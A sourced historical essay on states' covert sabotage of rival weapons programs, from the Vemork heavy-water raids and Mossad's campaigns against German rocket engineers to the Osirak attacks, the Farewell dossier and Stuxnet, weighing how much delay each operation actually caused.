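# Covert sabotage of rival technology programs, from Stuxnet to targeted killings

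## What covert sabotage is, and why its effect is hard to measure

Covert sabotage of a weapons program is an attempt by one state to slow another's work through hidden damage, without going to war. States have tried it since at least the Second World War, mostly against nuclear programs, and the best-known recent target is Iran. They have used three main methods. Cyber sabotage uses malicious software to damage machinery or corrupt data. Supply-chain interference alters goods, parts or designs before they reach the rival. Targeted killing is the planned killing of a chosen individual, usually a scientist or engineer, by a state or its agents.

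The section of the U.S. Code on *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Because the definition depends on intent, an operation is still covert if newspapers identify its sponsor the next day. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a briefing for the US Congress, distinguishes this from a clandestine operation, in which the act itself is secret. A car bombing in Tehran can be covert but not clandestine, because people nearby hear the explosion. Corrupted software in a factory has to be clandestine as well as covert, because it loses most of its use once the engineers find it.

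### What it takes to make a bomb

Most of the cases involve uranium. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. Only the lighter one, uranium-235, can sustain a chain reaction, and it makes up 0.7% of the mixture. Enrichment raises this share to between 3 and 5% for an ordinary power reactor and to about 90% for a weapon. The isotopes are almost identical chemically, so engineers have to sort them by weight.

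Plants usually enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which Oelrich and Barzashka explain for lay readers in *How a Centrifuge Works*. Operators combine uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at about 56 °C, and feed the gas into a tube called the rotor, which may spin at more than 60,000 revolutions a minute. Heavier molecules concentrate near the wall and lighter ones nearer the axis, so separate tubes can draw off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Because each machine enriches the gas only slightly, plants pipe hundreds or thousands of them together into a cascade, in which each stage sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. The rotor's surface moves faster than sound, and the machine needs very exact balance, good bearings and parts that resist the corrosive gas. A saboteur can try to disrupt any of these.

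The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material; only the piping between them has to change. That makes a civilian plant alarming to its neighbors, and the arithmetic of enrichment makes it more so. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235. To reach 5%, a plant must throw out about 860 of the heavy atoms. Going on from there to 60% means throwing out about 128 more, and from 60 to 90% only about four. (This ignores the uranium-235 that a plant loses in its waste.)

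Breaking centrifuges delays a rival less as its uranium stock becomes more enriched, because most of the work of enrichment is done at low levels. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren (2026) measures this work in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. He calculates that producing a kilogram of 93% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 202 units. About 71% of that work is done by the time the material reaches 5%, and 97% by the time it reaches 60%, the level to which Iran began enriching in April 2021. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin 2025) puts the figure for 60% at more than 90%. Holdren estimates that 1% of the 20,000 or more centrifuges Iran had before June 2025 could turn a quarter of its 60% stock into material for three bombs in four and a half months.

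Enriched uranium must still be turned into a bomb, a step called weaponization. It starts with converting the gas to metal, then casting and machining the metal into a core. The bomb also needs high explosives around the core to squeeze it evenly, detonators and a firing circuit to set them off together, and a small source of neutrons to start the chain reaction. Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for this step once the material is in hand. Lincy and Milhollin point out that a state can prepare the other components while it enriches, on a laboratory scale that outsiders would struggle to notice. Iran Watch, the website that published their timetable, gives the example of explosives, which Iran's munitions industry already designs and makes for ordinary weapons. Outsiders can judge progress on a detonator with far less confidence than inspectors can count centrifuges.

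### How the tools slow the work

The most direct method is to break the equipment. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* describes two ways of wrecking rotors in the code of Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. An earlier, very elaborate part of the code raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later, simpler part changed how fast they spun.

Sabotaged software can also spoil a program's results while leaving every machine intact. A simulation that returns slightly wrong numbers may lead designers to change a sound design or trust one that will fail. A doctored component or drawing has the same effect. The victim's secrecy helps the attacker, since a program that buys through smugglers and front companies has few good ways to check what arrives and no recourse when it fails.

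Killing a scientist removes expertise that documents do not fully convey. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, Jordan and Whitlark (2025) write that proponents also hope to frighten the scientist's colleagues and warn off foreigners who might help. Jordan and Whitlark are doubtful, because thousands more people may work in Iran's program, and the dead scientist may become a martyr in whose name the government redoubles its efforts.

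Sabotage can also delay a program by creating distrust. Diplomatic Courier's *The Dark Arts of Statecraft*, drawing on the historian Rory Cormac, argues that even an exposed operation can serve the attacker, because the victim must wonder how many others went unnoticed. A program that finds one faulty part has to test the rest, question its suppliers and perhaps its staff, and repeat old measurements, which takes time even if no other part is faulty. Warner's *A Matter of Trust* (2019), published in the CIA's journal, treats covert action in general as a way of shifting patterns of trust and allegiance. But distrust also leads to better security, which makes the program harder to sabotage again.

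### Why a state prefers an attack it can deny

An air raid is plainly an attack. The attacker may lose aircraft to air defenses, and afterwards it faces a government whose public has seen the bombs fall. A deniable attack leaves that government more room. It can blame a technical fault, keep quiet, or accuse its enemy and do nothing further. An attack "below the threshold of open war" mostly means a harmful attack that both governments can still treat as something less than war, though lawyers use the phrase more strictly. The threshold depends on what the victim will tolerate, which the attacker has to guess. Denial can work even if it fools nobody, as long as the victim also prefers not to fight.

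Tools small enough to hide usually do limited damage, and states sometimes choose an open attack instead. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) find that open attacks are more likely when a state believes that the country seeking the bomb might use it or might behave aggressively in other ways. Covert tools would then suit cases where the danger seems serious but not worth a war.

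William Tobey takes a bleaker view of the killings. In *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012), he calls such plots "products of desperation", which a state attempts when it sees no military or diplomatic way out of a threat to its existence. He argues that they offer at most some delay and some deniability, while risking retaliation, damaging diplomacy and making inspectors' work harder. His account does not fit June 2025 very well, because Israel had a military option and used it, killing at least 14 nuclear scientists in the same campaign and openly claiming the killings.

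### The comparison nobody can observe

Delay is the time between the date a program would have reached a goal without interference and the date it actually reached it. Observers can see only the actual date.

The dispute over Stuxnet illustrates this difficulty. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* cited an early assessment, in a January 2011 New York Times report, that the worm had significantly disrupted and so delayed Iran's efforts. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, later pointed out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. In 2013 Ivanka Barzashka, who co-wrote the centrifuge primer, published *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* in the journal of RUSI, a London defense institute. RUSI's summary of the article calls the claim that Stuxnet stalled the program "easily refuted".

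Even if a stock of enriched uranium grew tenfold after an attack, it might have grown fifteenfold without one. *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes Barzashka herself granting that growth "could have occurred at an even faster rate". She also insisted that there was no setback, and the two claims can both be true. The Cato Institute also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who says the worm "at best" temporarily slowed the enrichment rate. They disagree partly about how much the worm slowed growth, which nobody recorded, and partly about whether slower growth counts as a delay.

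An analyst can estimate when a sabotaged program would otherwise have succeeded from its earlier trend, its announced plans or the experience of other countries. According to Hymans (2012), in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, half or more of the bomb projects that states have begun since 1970 failed outright, and most of the successful ones took much longer than expected. He blames rulers who undermine the professionalism of their own scientists. In Yugoslavia, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of the book, Tito ordered his generals to match India's 1974 nuclear test, and they failed to do so. China, which gave a gifted manager the freedom to do the work, succeeded in about five years. A sabotaged program that runs late may have run late anyway, so an attacker who takes credit for the whole delay will overstate the effect of the sabotage.

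The size of the delay also depends on which goal is being measured. If weapon design is the slow part, breaking centrifuges may not delay the project overall. Lincy and Milhollin note that until mid-2024, the US intelligence community held that Iran was not carrying out the key work needed for a testable device. If Iran's leaders had not decided to build a bomb, sabotage in those years could not postpone one. It could only lengthen the time they would need if they did decide to build one. An attacker may value that extra time highly, but writers on the subject often confuse it with a delay to an actual bomb.

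The known cases are also a skewed sample. Sabotage that works perfectly looks like bad workmanship and may never be recorded, whereas failed plots often end up in court or in the press. Agencies also leak successes they are proud of, which skews the sample in the other direction. A government can hide a bad batch of valves for decades but can seldom hide a scientist's death for long. Jordan and Whitlark have gathered nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists, and nobody has a comparable count of faulty parts. It is also hard to separate the effect of one operation from that of others. The abstract of a talk by Lindsay at the Hertie School in Berlin describes Stuxnet as part of two decades of separate campaigns, so even a good estimate of Iran's total delay would not show how much of it the worm caused.

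Finally, both sides have reasons to misstate the damage. After Stuxnet, Iran's government admitted only to problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges, while *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of about 9,000. The Israeli military called its killings of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 "a significant blow" to Iran's ability to get weapons of mass destruction. The number of dead is also unsettled. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* lists eleven whom the Israeli military named but puts the total at almost 20.

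We can't correct for this by assuming that victims always play damage down and attackers always play it up. Barzashka argues that Iran benefited from the world's belief that its program had suffered a major setback, because it could then "progress quietly." An attacker that wants to stay hidden can hardly boast about the damage it did. Langner suspects that Stuxnet's makers changed their purpose between 2008 and 2009, when they realized they were running the first field test of a new kind of weapon. If he is right, the delay to Iran's program is a poor measure of what they thought they had achieved.

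The effect of open bombing is also uncertain. After the strikes of June 2025, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) put the setback to Iran's enrichment at several months at least, "or even years by some estimates". Holdren, writing in May 2026, thought it impossible to tell from public information how soon Iran could have the material for a weapon. Those attacks were acknowledged and hit sites whose locations were publicly known, so estimates of what a hidden attack achieved should have even wider margins.

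### The main episodes, 1943 to 2026

- February 1943: Norwegian commandos blow up heavy-water equipment at Vemork, in German-occupied Norway.
- December 1944: Moe Berg, a US agent posing as a physics graduate, attends a talk in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, a possible target; Rehman (2025) opens *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* with the scene.
- 1962–63: Israeli agents threaten and send letter bombs to German rocket engineers working for Egypt.
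- 1980: Bombs hit the home and firm of an Italian engineer linked to Iraq's program; Jordan and Whitlark report the allegation that Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, planted them.
- Early 1980s: The CIA reportedly feeds faulty technology to Soviet buyers, using a Soviet source code-named Farewell.
- 2000: In Operation Merlin, the CIA passes a flawed design for a bomb component to Iran.
- Mid-2000s: Unknown programmers write fast16, sabotage software that researchers recovered much later.
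- 2007 onwards: Attackers kill ten scientists from Iran's program before June 2025, by Jordan and Whitlark's count.
- 2009–10: Stuxnet breaks centrifuges at Natanz.
- November 2020: A remotely operated machine gun kills Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear program.
- April 2021: An explosion cuts the power at Natanz, and Iran blames Israel.
- 13 June 2025: Israel opens a 12-day air campaign against Iran, which the United States joins.
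- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel begin a second open campaign against Iran.

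## Raids, threats and killings before Iran, as the archives show them

Before 1991, states used raids, bombs, threats and killings against weapons programs in Germany, Egypt, Iraq and Pakistan. Archives, trials and memoirs prove who was responsible for some of these operations, and in a few cases the service responsible has admitted its part. For many others, responsibility is only alleged, based on motive, press reports or unnamed officials. The results of those operations are harder to judge because an unidentified attacker's aims are uncertain.

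### Germany: heavy water and Heisenberg

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Graphite works, and the Americans used it, but so does heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. The German program, the Uranverein or "Uranium Club", began in April 1939 and settled on heavy water, according to the Nuclear Museum's history of the sabotage. Germany had no plant that made it, according to Archaeology's *The Secrets of Sabotage* (2018). Its supply came from a fertilizer works at Vemork, in the Norwegian mountains, which produced heavy water as a by-product. By the start of 1942 the works was making 100 kilograms a month, and the Germans soon asked for more, according to *The Heroes of Telemark*, an account by the works' owner, Hydro.

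The Allies knew little about what the Germans were doing with heavy water. According to Hydro, London and Washington knew that two German physicists were working on fission, and assumed that heavy water had something to do with Hitler's threats of a secret weapon. The first attempt on the plant, Operation Freshman in November 1942, failed, killing 41 British commandos and alerting the Germans to the target, according to Defense Media Network. On the night of 27 February 1943, nine Norwegians sent by Britain's Special Operations Executive broke into the basement and blew up the cells where the heavy water collected. Their handlers had not told them what the Germans wanted it for, according to WW2 Days' *Norwegian Commandos Halt Heavy Water Production*. American bombers hit the plant in November 1943, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining stock towards Germany.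 The Allies have long admitted all of this, and Norway honors the men as heroes.

The effect on a German bomb is much less certain. Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so the months lost at Vemork could not have stopped it from winning the war, though Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* claims that they "may very well have prevented a German victory". The German army had concluded early in 1942 that no bomb would be ready in time to affect the war. The physicists' last reactor experiment, at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, still could not sustain a chain reaction. Even with a working reactor, they would have had to produce plutonium, extract it and design a weapon.

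Historians mostly attribute the failure of the German nuclear program to the army's decision and a shortage of resources. The Nuclear Museum says only that the raid "played a part" in hindering the Germans. *Heavy Water and the Wartime Race for Nuclear Energy* distinguishes heavy water's real importance from its "perceived importance", and the book's description notes that Germany alone "staked everything on heavy water". The raids may therefore have delayed a German reactor considerably, but they can hardly have delayed a German bomb, because nobody was seriously trying to build one.

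The Americans also considered kidnapping or killing Werner Heisenberg, the German program's best-known physicist. Émigré physicists had suggested kidnapping him as early as 1942. In December 1944, Moe Berg, a former baseball player working for the wartime intelligence service, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with orders to shoot him if anything he said suggested that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg decided not to shoot. The historian Wellerstein (2012) tells the story in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* as part of a broader argument about when killing a scientist might work.

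Wellerstein thinks that the deaths of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence in 1943 or 1944 would have delayed the American bomb project by months or more. They knew a great deal that nobody had written down, and they kept up the morale of thousands. In 1941 others could probably have replaced them, and by July 1945 the work was mostly done. He also thinks that a program's structure matters more than its size, since a large program can still depend on a few people. By this reasoning, shooting Heisenberg in December 1944 would have achieved nothing. His program was not far enough along for his death to set it back, and the war in Europe ended less than five months later.

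American officials also feared attacks on their own scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave about half a dozen scientists bodyguards, and Fermi had orders not to walk alone in the evening. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission, fearing that the Soviet Union might kidnap or kill its people, began vetting trips to Europe by anyone who knew its most sensitive secrets.

### Egypt: the German rocket engineers

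In July 1962 Egypt paraded surface-to-surface missiles. This surprised the Mossad, which had dismissed earlier reports as bravado. The best account of what the agency did next is its own 184-page study, which it wrote in 1982 and released with deletions forty years later. The Israeli defense journalist Oren (2022) describes the study in *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

The men behind Egypt's missiles were veterans of Germany's wartime rocket program. *An atmosphere of near panic*, The Jerusalem Post's extract from Ronen Bergman's book *Rise and Kill First*, names Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz, Paul Goercke and Hans Krug (Heinz Krug in other accounts). They worked at a research institute in Stuttgart, felt underused, and in 1959 offered their services to President Nasser. About 35 more Germans followed, on very high salaries. In August 1962 Israeli agents photographed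 an order by Pilz listing materials for 900 missiles, and Israeli experts feared that Egypt meant to arm the missiles with radioactive or chemical warheads.

The intelligence also showed that the guidance systems barely worked, so the missiles could not be mass-produced. Isser Harel, the Mossad's chief, concluded that the project would collapse without the Germans, and he planned to kidnap or kill them. Israel's defense ministry was much calmer. Its own engineers were working on comparable weapons, and Oren describes a struggle between these engineers, military intelligence and Harel, who strongly disliked Germany and had no assessment staff of his own.

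Harel began with Krug, who ran the group's purchasing company in Munich. On 11 September 1962 an Iraqi-born agent posing as an Egyptian met him at his office and went with him to a villa outside the city, where three others knocked him down and tied him up. They took him to Marseille in a hidden compartment of a camper van and flew him, sedated, to Israel. He talked for months and offered to return to Munich as an Israeli agent. Harel judged that too risky and had him shot north of Tel Aviv. Meanwhile a man resembling Krug traveled around South America on papers in his name, to suggest that he had run off with the money.

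Letter bombs followed. Oren notes that some wounded secretaries or laboratory assistants rather than the engineers, and a parcel sent to the rocket factory reportedly killed five Egyptians. In February 1963 gunmen tried and failed to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist working on the guidance system, near his home in Lörrach. In March Swiss police arrested a Mossad agent, Joseph Ben-Gal, and Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked for Egypt and changed sides. The two men had met Goercke's daughter in Basel and pressed her to bring her father home. A Swiss court convicted both, and Harel lost his job within weeks of the arrests.

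The Swiss verdict proves the threats against Goercke's family. The Mossad's study amounts to an admission of the letter bombs, the break-ins and the payments to journalists. The account of Krug's killing comes mainly from Bergman, who cites internal Mossad reports and quotes the agent who lured Krug.

The rocket engineers eventually left and Nasser never got his missiles, but the bombs were probably not the main reason. The violence had largely stopped by the spring of 1963. The historian Thomas Riegler, in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahlen* (2016), dates the German contribution to Egypt's arms program to 1958–1969, though popular accounts say the scientists had left by the end of 1963.

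Job offers in West Germany addressed the grievance that had sent these men to Cairo. Bonn was slow to help. Riegler describes the West German and Austrian governments as passive and unsympathetic to Israel's view, and the Publishers Weekly review of *Operation Damocles*, Roger Howard's history of the affair, mentions Israeli entreaties to officials there. Fear may well have made the offers more attractive once they came. A dated list of who left, and for what job, would settle much of this, but no such list seems to be public. The missiles also had an unsolved guidance problem, so the program might have failed even if every engineer had stayed.

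The Mossad's historians were unsure that the campaign had been worth it, and their study suggests that Israel may have exaggerated the whole affair. Agents photographed 30,000 pages within several weeks, which took analysts away from other work, and Harel gave spying on Egypt, Syria and Jordan a lower priority while he pursued Germans across Europe. His leaks to the press also clashed with Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion's policy of friendship with West Germany, which was helping to pay for Israel's reactor at Dimona.

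### Iraq: the reactor and its builders

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak or Osiraq. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the deal the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. He had in mind a plutonium weapon. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and an Italian firm was supplying the shielded cells in which Iraq could have separated it.

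On the night of 5–6 April 1979, intruders got into a high-security plant at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, and blew up reactor parts that were due to leave for Iraq within days. According to Time's 1981 account, *Attack*, the damage delayed delivery by two years. That seems too long, since the Israeli government approved an air raid on the reactor in October 1980 and first scheduled it for the following month.

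A "French Ecological Group" claimed the explosion. The police never caught anyone, and French officials suspected the Mossad. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, states as fact that Israeli agents did it. Ford (2005), in the US Air Force study *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, lists it among Israel's covert actions but warns that some items on the list may have nothing to do with Israel. Israeli responsibility remains an allegation, though a strong one. *Operation Opera*, an online encyclopedia article, says France responded by requiring French personnel to supervise the reactor in Iraq. If so, the added foreign observers may have slowed any Iraqi bomb program more than the damage to the core did.

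In June 1980 someone bludgeoned Yahya el-Mashad, the Egyptian who headed Iraq's program, to death in his room at the Hotel Méridien in Paris. He had come to oversee the first shipment of nuclear material. Less than a month later the only witness, a prostitute named Marie-Claude Magal, also died violently. Newspapers blamed the Mossad at once. Time reported that the French suspected it too, while Ford writes that the French authorities were unconvinced. Wellerstein remarks that a beating doesn't sound like the Mossad's style, though he claims no expertise on the agency. ABC News' *Israel's Greatest Hits* lists the killing among operations that the press has attributed to Israel, nearly all of which Israel has disavowed. Israel's responsibility is alleged, on thinner evidence than for La Seyne.

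On 7 August 1980 three bombs exploded at SNIA Techint, the Italian firm making the shielded cells. In August and September, scientists and technicians connected with the project received threatening letters signed by a "Committee to Safeguard the Islamic Revolution". The name suggested an Iranian group, and Iran had reasons to fear an Iraqi bomb. Iraq invaded Iran that September, and Iranian aircraft bombed the reactor soon afterwards, with little effect. Most writers assume that Israel sent the letters and planted the bombs, but nobody has proved it. Several French technicians reportedly resigned, but the French and Italian governments did not cancel their contracts and the work continued.

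If Israel was behind all of this, the efforts failed by its own standard, because it still concluded that it had to bomb the reactor. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes. Ford counts seven years of diplomacy, publicity and covert action before Israel reached that conclusion.

### How Iraq's program changed after the raid

Ford believes the raid gave Israel at least five to ten years. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the figure as high as 15. Reiter, a political scientist whose article came out in the same month as Ford's study, thinks the raid caused no substantial delay. Part of the disagreement is about how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The estimates Reiter collects are about 1 kilogram a year from the CIA, 2 from the Iraqis, 4 from the French and 8 from the Israelis. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms,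 so Iraq would have had to work undetected for around five years if the CIA was right, and for less than eight months if the Israelis were.

It is just as important whether Iraq could have diverted material without being detected. French technicians were always on site and filed daily reports. Reiter calculates that diverting enough material for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. Roger Richter, a former inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency, was less confident that diversion would be detected. Critics of the inspection plan pointed out that Iraq could simply keep inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980. Reiter replies that some French staff stayed on throughout that episode and that the agency later accounted for all the fuel. His argument seems stronger. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing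 of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reported on declassified American cables suggesting that the European builders had already quietly contained Iraq's ambitions.

The most thorough study of the raid's aftermath is Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources. She found that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path, but also triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist". USC Dornsife quotes her as calling Iraq's earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized". The new program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

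Her claim that no weapons program existed before 1981 appears to conflict with Reiter's report that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Both can be true if the order produced little organized work, which would fit her description. The two accounts agree that after the raid Iraq gave up on producing plutonium in a reactor that foreigners watched and turned to enriching uranium in secret, as Arms Control Wonk (2005) also notes. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a program underground and leave the attacker with "a false sense of security".

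Figures for the program's growth vary. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold rise in scientists and funding, with work on a weapon under way by 1987. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, estimated that 12,000 scientists and technicians were working on a bomb within six years, according to History News Network. His numbers warrant caution because he also said that Iraq salvaged 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium from the rubble, about twice what Reiter says France had shipped, and he changed his public position more than once on whether Iraq could have fooled the inspectors.

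Defenders of the raid can still argue that the slower path mattered. Kenneth Pollack, a former official on the US National Security Council, argued that the raid set Saddam back just enough to leave him without a bomb in 1991, when war and then inspections ended his chances. This assumes that he would have pushed as hard without the raid. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the program that came close in 1991 was largely a response to the bombing, and it was stopped because Saddam chose to invade Kuwait, for which the attackers of 1981 can hardly take credit.

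In March 1990 a gunman shot and killed Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery designer, at the door of his apartment in Brussels. Bull was building Iraq a "supergun" with a barrel over 100 meters long. The case remains unsolved, though Israel is the most common suspect. The gun was never finished. Bull's death may be one reason, but British customs officers also seized sections of the barrel a few weeks later, and the Gulf War followed within a year.

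### Pakistan: the European suppliers

Pakistan's nuclear program depended on European firms for its enrichment equipment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led the enrichment work, bought vacuum valves and other parts from German and Swiss companies. These parts had civilian uses, and the German and Swiss governments interpreted their export rules loosely. In 1980 American diplomats pressed both governments to intervene, without success. An internal American note described the Swiss attitude as a "hands-off approach".

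The bombs began a few months later, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of what the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung found in Swiss and American archives. On 20 February 1981 a bomb exploded at the house of a senior employee of Cora Engineering, in Switzerland. On 18 May another damaged the Wälischmiller factory in Markdorf, in southern Germany. On 6 November a third hit the office of the engineer Heinz Mebus in Erlangen, killing his dog. *Deception*, a book by the journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, puts the Mebus bomb first and inside his home, as quoted in Dawn's *Mossad targeted Dr Qadeer's associates, says book*. Neue Zürcher Zeitung saw the police files, so its dates are probably more reliable.

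Callers speaking English or broken German also phoned other suppliers and warned that what had happened to Wälischmiller could happen to them. Sometimes they told whoever answered to record the message. Siegfried Schertler, the owner of the valve maker VAT, told the Swiss federal police that a man named David from the Israeli embassy in Germany had contacted him and urged him to give up this trade and go into textiles.

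An unknown "Organization for the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in South Asia" claimed the bombings. The Swiss historian Adrian Hänni thinks the Mossad was probably involved but says there is no "smoking gun". Schertler's statement is the most direct evidence, but it shows only that someone presenting himself as an Israeli diplomat tried persuasion, and responsibility for the bombings is still only alleged.

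The campaign does not appear to have worked. Jerenberg (2022), in *Israel tried to stop Swiss, German firms*, calls it unsuccessful, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It is unclear whether the campaign slowed any particular delivery, but the firms were making millions and their governments left them alone, so they had little reason to give up the trade over property damage and frightening calls. The clearest example is Mebus, who in 1987, six years after the bomb at his office, attended a series of meetings in Switzerland with Khan's group and the head of Iran's nuclear energy commission about helping Iran.

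## Faulty parts and false designs in the supply chain

The bombs and threatening calls of 1981 did not stop European firms from selling to Pakistan. An attacker that cannot prevent a sale can let it go ahead and sabotage the goods instead. It must first learn what the rival needs and cannot make at home, perhaps from a spy, from export applications or from the smugglers themselves. It then takes control of a supplier, a middleman or a shipment in transit and alters the goods, which must pass inspection on arrival and fail only later, ideally once the buyer trusts them and has built other things around them.

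In the 1970s the US Commerce Department found that Soviet agents were buying a banned computer through a dummy company. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, published in the CIA's journal in 1996, officials intercepted the container, filled it with sandbags and added a rude note. The Soviets lost the computer but knew at once that they had been caught. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, describes a subtler trick from the following decade. The president of Texas Instruments let Soviet agents obtain one of his firm's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam, after technicians had modified it to work properly for only the first few months. When equipment of this kind later broke down in a Soviet factory, the manager took the blame, because the KGB insisted that it had supplied the best the West could make.

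### The Farewell dossier

In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology through a network of field officers known as Line X. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in the directorate, evaluated the material Line X collected. From the spring of 1981 he passed the directorate's papers to French intelligence, which called him Farewell. The papers, about 4,000 in all, named more than 200 Line X officers, showed that Line X had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for, and listed what Moscow still wanted.

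Gus Weiss, an economist on the staff of Reagan's National Security Council, saw that the CIA could use this shopping list to choose what to counterfeit. In January 1982 he proposed to CIA director William Casey that the agency supply the missing items in versions that would seem genuine but later fail. Casey and Reagan agreed. By Weiss's account, doctored computer chips went into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading material on stealth aircraft and space defense.

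Weiss planned the operation and the CIA published his signed account of it, so there is little reason to doubt that the operation took place. His evidence about its effect is much weaker. He writes that the program "had great success", as its planner could be expected to think, but he gives no Soviet production figures or testimony.

He also argued that the operation would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the suspicious Soviets would then reject everything Line X had collected. But he says the Soviets never detected it, in which case they had no reason to distrust what they had stolen. The columnist William Safire claimed instead that all the software the KGB had stolen became suspect, and that thousands of worried technicians stopped or slowed their work. Oleson repeats Safire's claim. The two accounts cannot both be right, and neither cites Soviet documents.

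The operation may not have lasted long either. The KGB arrested Vetrov in February 1982, after he stabbed a fellow officer to death, so the shopping list stopped growing just as the CIA began to use it. Western governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X collapsed in Europe. The expulsions probably hurt Soviet collection more than the doctored goods did, but they also cut off the route for those goods.

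Weiss's most striking example, the Soviet space shuttle, may weaken his case. He says it used a design that NASA had rejected. Oleson adds that the shuttle, Buran, never flew, but it made one successful flight without a crew in November 1988. If Weiss is right about the design's origin, NASA had rejected one that was good enough to reach orbit and land.

### Did doctored software blow up a Soviet pipeline?

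Safire's column, which Taipei Times (2004) carried, also credited the CIA with a huge explosion in Siberia. The claim comes from Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. Reed's memoir, *At the Abyss*, appeared a month after the column. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported that Reed presented the blast as just one example of "cold-eyed economic warfare".

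According to Reed, the Soviets failed to buy pipeline control software at a trade show in Texas and sent an agent to steal it from a Canadian supplier. The CIA, forewarned by Vetrov's papers, altered the code first. The software ran the pumps and valves normally for four or five months, then ran a pressure test far beyond what the welds could withstand. Reed's colleagues expected leaks along the line, but he wrote that the welds blew apart in the largest non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space. The Air Force's intelligence chief estimated the blast at three kilotons. US warning officers feared a missile launch until Weiss told the staff not to worry.

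Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in Tyumen, the region where the explosion probably would have happened, called this story "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He remembered a pipeline explosion in April 1982, about 50 kilometers from Tobolsk. A government commission blamed the builders, who had left out a bend to absorb temperature changes and the weights needed to hold the pipe down in the marsh. On a warm day the pipe rose out of the ground and expanded. That night it shrank, snapped and threw a spark, starting a fire that spread to a parallel pipe 12 meters away. Nobody was hurt, and crews rebuilt the damaged sections in a day. The pipes served the city of Chelyabinsk and were not part of the line to western Europe, which was still under construction in 1982.

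Pchelintsev's account is specific, though as a retired KGB officer he has an obvious motive to deny that the CIA fooled his service. Reed's dates also do not fit the timeline. Weiss made his proposal in January 1982, and according to Oleson, the first doctored goods left within a few months. After the four or five months of normal running, the explosion could hardly have come before late summer, even if the Soviets installed the software on the day it arrived. That rules out April and makes June, another reported date, very unlikely. Pchelintsev said he knew of no other gas explosion in his region that year.

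Weiss's article, published eight years before Reed's book, mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no software or explosion. Secrecy may have kept him from saying more, and he died in 2003, before Reed's book came out. According to Oleson's footnotes, the US government has released nothing to confirm the story. They also quote Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, who found no press reports from 1982 to support it and considered the evidence too "thin and questionable" to count as a proven case. An anonymous source cited there instead blames an engineer who raised the pressure in a leaking line until a passing train ignited the gas. That sounds like the 1989 disaster near Ufa, misdated to 1982.

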